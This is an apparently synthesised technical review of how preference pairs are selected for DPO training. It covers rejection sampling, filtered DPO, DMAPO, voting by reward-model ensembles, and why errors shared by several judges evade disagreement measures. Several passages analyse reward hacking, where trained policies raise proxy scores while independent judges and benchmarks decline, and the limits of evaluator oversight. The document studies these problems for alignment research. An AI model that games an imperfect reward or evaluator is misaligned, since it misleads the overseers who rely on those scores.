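Human raters saw one response from each of the three policies and picked the best. They chose the RSO policy's summaries 48% of the time, against 21% for human-labelled pairs and 10% for ordinary samples. On dialogue the shares were 31%, 15% and 22%. The raters' choices therefore matched the automatic measures in placing RSO first on both tasks, but on summaries the raters put ordinary samples last, whereas ordinary samples came second on all three automatic measures.

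The gold reward model is a weak safeguard here because it was trained on the same human labels as the proxy. One variant of the experiment replaced the DPO loss with a hinge loss that omits the reference policy. With rejection sampling, this variant had the highest proxy and gold win rates on summaries, 93.4% and 84.4%, but its win rate was only 69.3% when judged by PaLM 2-L, below that of the DPO policy. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which the gold win rate did not reveal.

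Further tests on the summaries suggest that the benefit comes more from concentrating on high-scored responses than from following the optimal policy precisely. Using all 64 samples in 32 pairs gave a 68.8% win rate as judged by PaLM 2-L, about the same as using eight ordinary samples. A knockout tournament among the 64, in which winners appear in several pairs, reached 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%. Running a tournament among the eight accepted responses raised the proxy win rate by one percentage point but did not improve the PaLM 2-L win rate.

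### The temperature as a measure of trust

Liu and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a measure of how far to trust the reward model. They tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summaries, and 0.5 worked best. They measured this by win rate under the proxy itself, so overoptimisation cannot explain why $\beta = 0$ did worse. A likelier reason is that the eight highest-scored responses are close in quality, which leaves little contrast within a pair and makes the labels less reliable. Xiao and colleagues' worst result also came from pairing two high-scored responses.

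The researchers also gave the DPO loss its own coefficient of 0.05, although the original derivation uses the same $\beta$ throughout. With sampled labels and unlimited training, a one-point lead in reward would multiply a response's relative probability by $e^{20}$ at 0.05, but only by $e^{2}$ at the 0.5 used for sampling. RSO therefore draws its pairs from a moderate policy but trains towards a much more extreme one.

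*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a temperature can protect against a faulty reward model. In one test, the researchers made the proxy reward inaccurate at the top of its range, and the true reward of best-of-$n$ responses eventually fell as $n$ grew. Soft best-of-$n$, which picks one of the $n$ responses at random, favouring those with higher scores, considerably improved the true reward when its temperature was well chosen. However, this method selects final answers, so the result does not show what DPO would learn from pairs selected the same way.

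### A pessimistic score in the same rule

A temperature discounts every score equally, while an ensemble can discount the particular scores on which its members disagree. Combining the two only requires replacing $r$ in the acceptance rule with a pessimistic score $\tilde r$. The algorithm then proposes and accepts a response with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\tilde r(x,y)/\beta)$, so accepted responses follow the optimum of the pessimistic objective, again in the limit of unlimited candidates. This result is derived from the algorithm, and a limited literature search found no study that had tested it experimentally.

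In the example, using the lower bound with $\lambda = 1$ instead of the mean changes the first-pass acceptance probabilities at $\beta = 0.5$:

| Response | Mean score | Accepted | Lower bound | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 2.0 | 100% |
| B | 2.7 | 100% | 0.69 | 7% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2% | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.5% | −2.45 | 0.01% |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic score that suits this rule. For $K$ equally weighted reward models it is

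$$\tilde r(y) = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k(y)/\beta}\Big)$$

The combined score $\tilde r$ approaches the mean of the scores when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is small. Keeping only the first correction to the mean gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is Coste and colleagues' uncertainty-weighted rule with the weight fixed by $\beta$. In the acceptance rule, $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$ becomes the harmonic mean of the weights $\exp(r_k/\beta)$ from the individual models, so the lowest score has the most influence. At $\beta = 0.5$, B scores 0.65 and D scores −2.45. These scores are almost the same as those from the lower bound, but this formula has no separate $\lambda$ to tune. Like the lower bound, it needs reward models that share a zero point.

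Two related papers test or analyse parts of the idea. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimated reward and outputs the policy just described, the reference policy reweighted by the penalised reward. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a DPO experiment in which pairs from regularised best-of-n produced a better model than pairs from ordinary best-of-n. This result supports selecting responses cautiously before DPO, but the method did so by keeping selections close to the reference policy and did not use an ensemble.

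Pessimistic sampling alone would not make the trained policy pessimistic. With unlimited data, DPO learns the scores used to label the pairs, so the last step of RSO would also need to use the pessimistic score. With limited data, the selection has more influence, but mostly because B would seldom appear in a pair, so DPO would learn neither to prefer it nor to avoid it.

Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses would avoid this problem, since imitating samples from the pessimistic optimum reproduces that policy without any labels. But it might lose much of DPO's effectiveness. In Liu and colleagues' summarisation experiments, with PaLM 2-L as the judge, imitating the highest-scored response won 53.8% of comparisons, against 67.7% for DPO on human-labelled pairs.

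RSO also accepts eight responses for every prompt, however uncertain the ensemble's scores for them are. As with pessimistic labels, a penalty shared by all the candidates cancels out, so a developer would need a separate rule to discard prompts whose responses all have uncertain scores.

### Filtered DPO: dropping pairs that the policy has overtaken

A pair can carry a correct label and still be harmful if both of its responses are poor, because DPO then raises the relative probability of a poor response. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, address this problem. Before each epoch, the policy writes a new response $y$ to every prompt in the dataset, and a reward model scores it against the pair's chosen response $y_c$. The algorithm permanently discards the pair if

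$$r(x,y) > r(x,y_c)$$

and then trains on the remaining pairs for one epoch. The new responses serve only as a standard of comparison and never enter the training data. A wrong score can therefore remove a good pair or leave a bad one in place, but unlike in RSO it cannot create a bad pair or reverse a label.

The rule ignores the rejected response. Morimura and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of one good response does little harm, since the policy can produce many others, whereas raising the probability of a poor response takes probability away from better ones. They also show that one small DPO step changes the chosen response's probability about $\delta$ times as much as the rejected one's, where $\delta$ is the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. This is because the step moves both log-probabilities by similar amounts, and the same shift is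 a larger absolute change for a likelier response. The result assumes that the two gradients are equally large and nearly orthogonal, which roughly held for 120 pairs of GPT-2 responses to a single prompt. It doesn't support focusing on the chosen response when that response is the less probable of the two.

For the main experiments, a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project acted as the gold model. It labelled three versions of AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions:

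- The low-quality version paired two responses from the initial policy.
- The high-quality version paired the best of 16 responses with a random one of the other 15.
- The mixed version took half of its pairs from each.

The policies were Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The filter was a reward model no larger than the policy and trained on the same pairs.

Ordinary DPO reached a lower gold reward on mixed data than on high-quality data, while PPO did about equally well on both. With the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on mixed data matched ordinary DPO on high-quality data over five runs. The filter also improved the 160-million-parameter policy on mixed data. On low-quality data, that policy's gain was 4.1% with a standard error of 1.9%, which is weaker evidence.

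Filtered DPO ran for up to twice as many epochs but took fewer training steps, because filtering shrank the dataset. The learning curves of the 160-million-parameter policy on mixed data suggest that its advantage did not come simply from training less. When plotted against KL divergence, the gold reward of filtered DPO approached that of ordinary DPO on high-quality data. The filter therefore seems to have improved quality at a given distance from the reference policy, which a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping would not do.

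A second set of experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and Anthropic's dialogue data. A quarter of the data were the dataset's original responses, and the initial policy wrote the rest:

| Data | Method | Gold reward | GPT-4o win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpfulness | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
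| Harmlessness | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

When half of the responses were originals, the gain in gold reward on helpfulness shrank from 0.52 to 0.13. This is expected if the filter works by removing poor responses, since there were fewer to remove. Two human annotators preferred the filtered policy's responses in 66% of judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness, but each figure comes from only 50 prompts.

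These results show that a reward model can usefully filter pairs before and during DPO. They are weaker evidence about a synthetic pipeline where the reward model also labels the pairs. The gold model labelled the AlpacaFarm pairs and the generated dialogue pairs, so the labels were correct by the experiment's own standard and the filter mostly removed weak responses.

### When the filtering model is wrong

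Errors in the filter accumulate in two ways, the first of which is through repetition. In each epoch, the filter compares the chosen response with a fresh sample from the policy and permanently drops the pair if the chosen response loses. A good response that loses to 10% of the policy's samples has only a 19% chance of surviving 16 comparisons, the maximum number in the 160-million-parameter runs. The number of pairs did fall roughly exponentially.

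Fixed errors have the opposite effect. If the reward model consistently overrates a chosen response, the response passes the filter every time, and its share of the data grows as other pairs drop out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have badly overrated chosen responses and always pass, while the filter removes 30% of the remaining others before each epoch. After five rounds, those 100 pairs make up 40% of the data instead of 10%. Morimura and colleagues found that the share of poor pairs the filter caught fell from epoch to epoch, which they attribute to fixed errors in the reward model.

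An ensemble could help with these surviving pairs if some of its members score them correctly. The developer would have to choose whether to require all members to agree before discarding a pair, which protects the dataset, or before keeping it, which protects the policy. Morimura and colleagues tested something similar to the first option when they discarded a pair only if the new response led by a set margin. The filter made fewer wrong removals but missed more poor pairs, and the policy generally did worse. This favours the second option, although it would shrink the dataset faster, and none of these experiments used an ensemble.

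Smaller reward models also produced better policies than larger ones, contrary to Gao and colleagues' finding for direct reward maximisation. Morimura and colleagues do not explain why. Changes that improve a reward model for reinforcement learning may therefore not improve it as a filter.

### When better responses help DPO

Both methods assume that DPO learns more from better responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption mathematically in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They first consider a single gradient step, ignoring how an update for one response affects similar responses. The step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often.

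At the start of training, the implicit rewards give each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, so whether DPO makes a response more or less probable depends on the responses it is compared with. A response with a true reward of 2 wins 88% of comparisons against responses with a reward of 0, so DPO makes it more probable. Against responses with a reward of 3, it wins only 27%, so DPO makes it less probable, even if it is better than most of what the policy produces. Raising the quality of both responses in a pair can therefore lower the probability of good ones. This may be another reason RSO did worse when it kept only the eight highest-scored candidates.

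The analysis then turns to a simplified model in which the prompt is a vector, the response is a number and the reward is minus the squared distance from the correct answer. The policy's responses are normally distributed around its own estimate. In this model, repeated rounds of DPO bring the policy to the correct answer with any sampling method that covers all responses. After $t$ rounds, the error in the policy's weights has shrunk to a fraction

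$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of its initial size, where $\sigma_0$ is the initial standard deviation of the responses. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, this is 4.8% after one round and 0.5% after ten.

Sampling quality affects how easily the optimiser finds the correct weights. Kim and colleagues compare pairs of two ordinary samples with pairs in which one response is the best of $K$. They measure how sharply the loss curves, because stronger curvature generally makes optimisation easier. By their formula, best-of-eight sampling gives about 1.7 times the curvature of ordinary sampling when the correct answer is far from the policy's estimate. Once the policy is centred on the correct answer, best-of-$K$ gives at most 75% of the ordinary curvature, so better responses help most while the policy is still poor. In a simulation, best-of-eight sampling approached the correct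 weights considerably faster than ordinary sampling, especially early on.

This analysis assumes a perfect reward. If the reward peaked at a wrong answer, the same formulas would apply with that answer as the target, and best-of-$K$ sampling would move the policy towards it faster. The analysis therefore explains why selecting good responses speeds up learning, but gives no reason to expect that selection protects against a faulty reward.

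### Is there really no reward hacking?

Kim and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on UltraFeedback. In the first round, the model wrote 16 new responses per prompt. A Skywork reward model scored these and the original, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The second round repeated this with the newly trained policy. On held-out prompts, the second-round policy beat ordinary DPO 58.6% of the time. Its win rate was 54.1% against a policy trained for two rounds on the unchanged data, so part of the advantage came from the extra round of training. The same Skywork model judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure improvement on the proxy reward.

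To check for reward hacking, the researchers ran four standard benchmarks and concluded that there was "no consistent evidence" of it. The scores were:

| Benchmark | DPO on original data | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.5% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
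| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 68.6% |

The conclusion is defensible for the first round, where two scores fell and two held steady or rose slightly, but it is too generous for the second. By then all four scores were below those of ordinary DPO, while the proxy reward had risen. Overoptimisation would produce this pattern of a rising proxy and falling independent measures. The discussion describes performance as largely stable and does not mention the largest drop, 7.6 points on IFEval.

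These results do not prove that the Skywork model rewarded something other than quality, because further DPO training can erode abilities such as instruction following even when the preferences are accurate. The natural control would have been the policy trained for two rounds on unchanged data, but Kim and colleagues report no benchmark scores for it. If that policy kept its IFEval score, the selected responses would be the likely cause of the decline. Scoring both policies' responses with a second reward model, trained on different preferences, would then help show whether the Skywork model was rewarding something other than quality.

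## DMAPO: keeping only responses on which several evaluators agree

Rejection sampling and filtered DPO each rely on the scores of one reward model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, keep a response only if three evaluators all score it high or all score it low. They call the method DMAPO, for data-centric multi-evaluator agreement for preference optimisation. It discards more than 96% of the responses. Their controls can be used to test whether agreement is what helps.

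### From 54,236 responses to 1,871

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model to be trained, wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset with human ratings. Three copies of the language model Qwen3-8B then scored every response from 1 to 10. One copy had a rubric for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy, the critic, listed flaws, each with a penalty of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. DMAPO subtracted the total penalty, capped at 0.15, from each of the three scores.

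With $s$ as the three adjusted scores, the gate is

$$\text{desirable: } \min s \ge 7 \text{ and } \mathrm{Var}(s) < 2.5, \qquad \text{undesirable: } \max s \le 4 \text{ and } \mathrm{Var}(s) < 2.5$$

All other responses are discarded, which leaves 951 desirable responses with an average score of 9.23 and 920 undesirable ones with an average of 2.42. The filter uses the lowest score to accept a desirable response and the highest to accept an undesirable one, so a single dissenting evaluator can keep a response out of either set.

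The main experiments use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. Its loss pushes the implicit reward of desirable responses above a running baseline and that of undesirable responses below it.

### What the controls isolate

Yao and colleagues rely mainly on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4o gives marks out of 10. They also report a length-controlled win rate against text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and accuracy on IFEval. The figures for trained models are averages over four runs:

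| Training data for KTO | Responses | MT-Bench | Win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 7.41 | 93.2% | 52.7% |
| Random sample | 1,871 | 7.10 | 91.6% | 52.8% |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 | 92.0% | 53.2% |
| Gate without variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 92.1% | 53.6% |
| Random part of that set | 1,871 | 7.20 | 91.8% | 53.3% |
| Gate without critic | 2,043 | 7.24 | – | – |
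| Full method | 1,871 | 7.50 | 95.5% | 57.3% |

On MT-Bench, only the full method improved the model's score, and by just 0.09 points. It beat the random sample by 0.40 points, mostly because KTO on random data lowered the score. IFEval gives stronger support because a program, not a language model, checks the answers. Accuracy on IFEval rose by 4.6 points with the full method and by at most 0.9 points with the controls.

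It is less clear which part of the method produced the improvement. KTO needs a label for every response, and Yao and colleagues do not explain how they labelled the random sample. The single-evaluator control used the 1,871 responses with the highest helpfulness scores, so it presumably included no clearly bad ones, while almost half of DMAPO's set is undesirable. The control may have done worse because it lacked bad examples rather than because it used only one evaluator.

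In a separate test, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.12 with one evaluator to 7.22 with two and 7.24 with three. Adding the critic removed only 172 more responses but raised the score to 7.50. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced Qwen as the evaluator, the selected set overlapped with the original by only 71%, yet the score barely changed, at 7.45. It would be odd if removing 172 responses affected the score far more than replacing over a quarter of the data.

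### What the variance limit can do

The variance limit is the part of the gate most like an ensemble's measure of disagreement, but it rejects few, if any, responses that meet the score thresholds. Three scores between 7 and 10 vary most when they are 7, 7 and 10, or 7, 10 and 10. If the variance is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, even these scores have a variance of only 2, which is within the limit of 2.5.

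Yao and colleagues appear to divide by two rather than three when they calculate the variance. This matches both the variance of 0.33 they give for scores of 9, 9 and 8 and their maximum of 27 over all candidates. The widest combinations then have a variance of 3 and fail, as do 1, 1, 4 and 1, 4, 4 at the lower end. Every other combination of whole-number scores that meets the thresholds passes.

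Removing the variance limit nevertheless increased the set from 1,871 responses to 4,297. If the two runs differed only in this limit, 56% of the responses that met the thresholds had one of those four combinations. That seems implausible, because the median variance over all candidates was zero, so at least half of them received the same score from all three evaluators. One possible explanation is that the run without the limit applied its thresholds to the average score instead of the minimum and maximum. In that case, the comparison between 7.24 and 7.50 reflects two changes to the gate.

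The critic's penalty has a similar problem. Subtracting the same penalty from all three scores leaves their variance unchanged. If the scores are whole numbers, as in all the published examples, any penalty makes a 7 fail, but no penalty within the cap can lower a 5 to 4. The critic can therefore only remove desirable responses whose lowest score was exactly 7, and caps of 0.05 and 0.15 should select identical data. But MT-Bench was 7.37 with a cap of 0.05 and 7.50 with a cap of 0.15. Unless some scores were fractional, the 0.13 difference came from something other than the selected responses, and it is larger than DMAPO's entire gain over the base model.

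Even if a variance limit removed many responses, it would not filter them by uncertainty in the sense used for reward-model ensembles. All three evaluators are the same model, Qwen, answering different questions, so the variance in their scores mostly reflects differences between a response's helpfulness, accuracy and brevity. A correct but long-winded answer should get a high variance even from perfect evaluators, and a factual error that Qwen fails to detect may produce none.

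In one published example, the gate discards a response claiming that intermittent fasting cures diabetes and prevents cancer. The evaluators gave it 6 for helpfulness, 3 for factuality and 7 for conciseness. It was too inaccurate to count as desirable, but the gate keeps bad examples only if they are bad in all three respects, and this one was concise. The policy therefore never learns to avoid it, even though a policy that exploits a weak evaluator might learn to produce fluent, brief and false answers like this.

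### Other judges, mathematics and a second model

Judges that had no part in the filtering also preferred DMAPO's responses. On 129 held-out prompts, GPT-4o preferred DMAPO's response in 50.4% of comparisons and that of a model trained with SimPO in 27.1%, a lead of 23 points. Claude Opus 4.7 gave DMAPO a lead of 24 points. On 200 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations not used in training, GPT-4o again gave it a lead of 24 points. The standard errors are about six to eight points, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance.

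These comparisons are stronger evidence for the pipeline as a whole than for requiring evaluators to agree. SimPO learned from 10,000 existing pairs, while DMAPO learned from Mistral's own responses, and that difference could account for part of DMAPO's lead. Yao and colleagues did not ask the independent judges to compare DMAPO with the random or single-evaluator controls.

The model's MT-Bench score for mathematics also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, about as much as its coding score rose (0.70). Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations and that the prompts contained little mathematics. With ordinary DPO the mathematics score fell even more, to 4.70, so the filter is probably not the only cause. All these changes are uncertain because each category has only about ten questions.

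With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, the gate accepted 3.41% of responses, almost the same share as before, but the benefit mostly disappeared. The MT-Bench score was 7.80 after training, compared with 7.85 for the base model, although the other training methods did worse, at 7.55 to 7.75. The gain on IFEval shrank to 0.7 points, and ordinary DPO matched it.

### DPO on the same responses

DPO needs a desirable and an undesirable response to the same prompt. Only 614 of the 13,559 prompts had both, which gave 742 pairs:

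| Method | Training data | MT-Bench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 7.41 | 93.2% |
| DPO | 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 7.08 | 92.4% |
| DPO | 742 DMAPO pairs | 7.35 | 93.2% |
| KTO | 1,871 DMAPO responses | 7.50 | 95.5% |

Training on the filtered pairs did much less harm than training on the larger dataset, but it did not improve on the base model. Some of the difference between the two DPO runs may be due to the filtered run having fewer updates. At a batch size of 16 and one epoch, 742 pairs give about 47 updates, compared with 625 for 10,000 pairs. There was no run on 742 randomly chosen pairs, so the results do not show how much the filter itself contributed.

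The pairs also come from an unusual group of prompts. If the accepted responses were spread over the prompts at random, they would form only about 50 pairs. The actual number is fifteen times higher, so the gate disproportionately selects prompts that the model sometimes answers very well and sometimes very badly. Many of these are probably questions with a definite right answer. If so, the model would learn little from DPO about open-ended requests, where a second evaluator's judgement of the label might matter more.

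### Six reward models voting before DPO

A closer test of an ensemble uses different models that judge the same thing. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had six public reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, vote on the existing labels of four preference datasets. A reward model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response the higher score. Yeh and Li removed or reversed the pairs that were voted down, either by all six models or by more than half, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on what remained. A reward model outside the six then scored the policies' responses. The table gives its average scores, which are comparable only within a column:

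| Treatment of the data | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority against: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority against: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six against: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six against: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o alone against: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
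| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote scored highest on every dataset, ahead of all twelve other cleaning methods. It also beat uncleaned data in 30 of 32 comparisons across DPO and seven other losses. This is good evidence that using several reward models can improve the data for DPO, and the judge that gave these scores did not take part in the vote. A second outside judge, OffsetBias, also ranked majority removal first on all four datasets.

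Some of the gain may come from training on less data. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without using the labels, also raised the score clearly on two datasets and very slightly on a third. Yeh and Li did not include a random subset of the same size as the majority-filtered data or report KL divergence, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing only the pairs that all six models reject nearly halved the score, while removing every pair that a majority rejects raised it by a third. This is strange because the majority filter removes all the pairs that the unanimous filter does, and more. The other two judges also scored the policy trained after unanimous filtering well below the uncleaned baseline, so the problem was in the policy. Yeh and Li do not explain the result, and they report only one value per setting, with no error range. The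 discrepancy suggests that scores vary considerably for reasons unrelated to label quality.

The majority rule removes pairs whose labels most of the six models reject, rather than pairs on which the models disagree, although Yeh and Li describe it as filtering on disagreement. It keeps a pair on which the models split three against three, since three is not more than half, and removes a pair whose label all six reject, even though they agree completely. This makes sense when the labels come from people or from another model. The rule would do nothing if the majority of the same six models had written the labels. Filtering those labels would require a stricter rule, such as unanimous support for the label, which Yeh and Li did not test.

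UltraFeedback, with its GPT-4 ratings, is the dataset closest to synthetic pairs, and the gain on it was only 0.14 points. With four other base models, majority removal changed the UltraFeedback score by between −0.07 and +0.11. The large and consistent gains were on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF.

Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected pairs from HelpSteer2 and often found a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Reversing the label cannot fix a poor prompt, which may be why removing pairs usually worked better.

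### Human checks of the filtered labels

Neither study measures how many of the discarded labels were wrong. The human check in *Skywork-Reward-V2* does so for reversed labels, but comparing its two-model filter with single baseline models left open whether agreement or better reward models made the difference. The full results help to separate the two:

| Reward models in the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
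|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the project's first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both newer models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was slightly worse than using the better one alone. They belong to the same series and may share many of their errors, in which case agreement between them adds little information. Combining the newer models added two points for kept labels and four for reversals. Most of the improvement came from training one reward model on carefully verified human judgements.

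In another test, *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a group of language models to filter pairs without human examples to guide them. A reward model trained on the result improved by only 0.1 points on average across benchmarks, compared with 2.3 points from human curation. All these data were used to train reward models, not DPO policies. *LongRM* (2025) applies DPO to data built from the agreement of several reward models, but the model it trains is also a reward model.

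### When evaluators judge different qualities

Other recent filters resemble DMAPO in combining scores for different qualities. *VC-Soup* (2026) uses a separate reward model for each value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and measures how far a pair's chosen response is better on all of them. Its measure is the cosine similarity between the list of margins and a list of ones. For $K$ margins with mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s_m$, this simplifies to

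$$\frac{\sum_k m_k}{\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2}} = \frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{\bar m^2 + s_m^2}}$$

A minimum similarity of 0.71 therefore keeps the same pairs as the margin-against-spread rule with $\kappa = 1$, and a minimum of 0.89 corresponds to $\kappa = 2$. The same formula can thus filter for uncertainty about one quality or for conflict between several, but a developer cannot tell from a low value which of the two caused it.

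Evaluators of different qualities can disagree on most response pairs. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the source ordered only 43.6% of pairs the same way. An agreement filter would discard the other 56%, even if both models were always right. The loss grows with the number of criteria. When *STAGE* (2026) required the chosen response to be no worse than the rejected one on any of 15 objectives, 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts yielded fewer than 2,000 training examples, though other sampling limits also reduced the number.

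The discarded pairs may also be useful. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that excluding every pair on which objectives conflict can remove informative examples and make the trained policy worse. Their method gives each objective its own label and its own DPO loss, so a pair can teach the policy that one response is more helpful and the other safer. Ordinary DPO has only one label per pair, so it cannot use the conflict in this way.

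A developer could separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving each criterion to more than one model. For example, the filter in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has two judge models each score a DPO pair on four criteria. It keeps the pair if both judges approve and all eight scores are at least 3 out of 5. If both judges give a pair 5 for correctness and 3 for realism, the scores differ only between criteria. If one gives 5 for correctness and the other gives 2, the label is in doubt. DMAPO's three scores cannot distinguish these cases, because each of its rubrics has only one evaluator.

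## Shared errors: what disagreement between reward models cannot detect

Agreement filters treat agreement between judges as evidence that a label is correct. That works when the judges make different mistakes, but they also agree when they all make the same mistake. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab distinguish errors that averaging removes from errors that it leaves in place, and find that disagreement measures only the first kind.

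### Quality, offset and error

Suppose $J$ judges score response $a$ to prompt $x$, and calibration has put their scores on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab write the score from judge $j$ as

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a)$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality. The offset $b_j$ is how much the judge overrates or underrates responses to this prompt on average. The error $e_j$ varies between responses and averages zero over the responses the policy might give. For example, marking every answer to a medical question one point too low is an offset, while overrating answers with citations contributes to $e_j$. Offsets can't change which response has the highest mean score, but errors can.

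Let $\bar e$ be the average of the judges' errors on one response. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Disagreement, $D$, is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have the same offset on each prompt, its expected value is

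$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

These two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$. With five judges, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.65, the error in the mean score has a variance of 0.72, and disagreement between the judges accounts for the other 0.28.

In a simple model that produces these numbers, all judges share an error $c$ with variance 0.65, and each judge also has an individual error $u_j$ with variance 0.35. Averaging five judges divides the variance of the individual errors by five, to 0.07, but does not reduce the shared error. Disagreement depends only on the individual errors, so a developer who treated the five scores as independent measurements would estimate from their spread that the mean has a standard error of 0.26, when the true figure is 0.85.

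An ensemble whose judges disagree more can be better than one whose judges disagree less. If the same five judges had uncorrelated errors, their expected disagreement would rise from 0.28 to 0.80, while the error variance of their mean would fall from 0.72 to 0.20. Within a single ensemble, however, unusually high disagreement on a response can still point to large individual errors.

If the judges' offsets for a prompt differ, they add to disagreement. Calibrating across a whole dataset does not remove these offsets for each prompt, but measuring disagreement on margins (the difference between a judge's scores for the two responses) does. Margins still do not reveal the shared error, because any part of that error that differs between the two responses changes every judge's margin by the same amount.

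### The effective number of judges

The variance formula also gives the number of independent judges that would produce an equally accurate mean:

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Five judges with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to 1.39 independent ones. No matter how many judges a developer adds at this correlation, the effective number stays below $1/0.65$, or 1.54.

The value of 0.65 comes from Afrin and Shihab's fit to two reward models. In a larger test, they combined four reward models from three model families and found an effective number of about 1.5. For both figures, they used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality, which can make errors look more correlated than they are.

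*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used human labels as the reference instead. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar models would never provide more than the equivalent of about 2.6 independent ones.

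The majority vote of all nine judges was correct on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These judges choose labels rather than give scores, so the results may not carry over to reward models. However, Kohli also tested pairwise preferences from *RewardBench*, a task much closer to labelling DPO pairs, and the effective number there was 2.0.

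Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly known relationship that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Some of this agreement is specific to questions with several wrong answers. When judges choose between only two responses, two wrong judges always agree, so what matters is how often they are both wrong about the same pair.

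More capable judges may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models had more correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Replacing every judge with a better one could therefore make the labels more accurate but make disagreement less useful for finding the remaining errors.

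### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Could a better statistic find the shared error in the same scores? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further information or assumptions. In this invented example, every judge gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of −1, and the offsets are zero:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from every judge | 1 | −1 |
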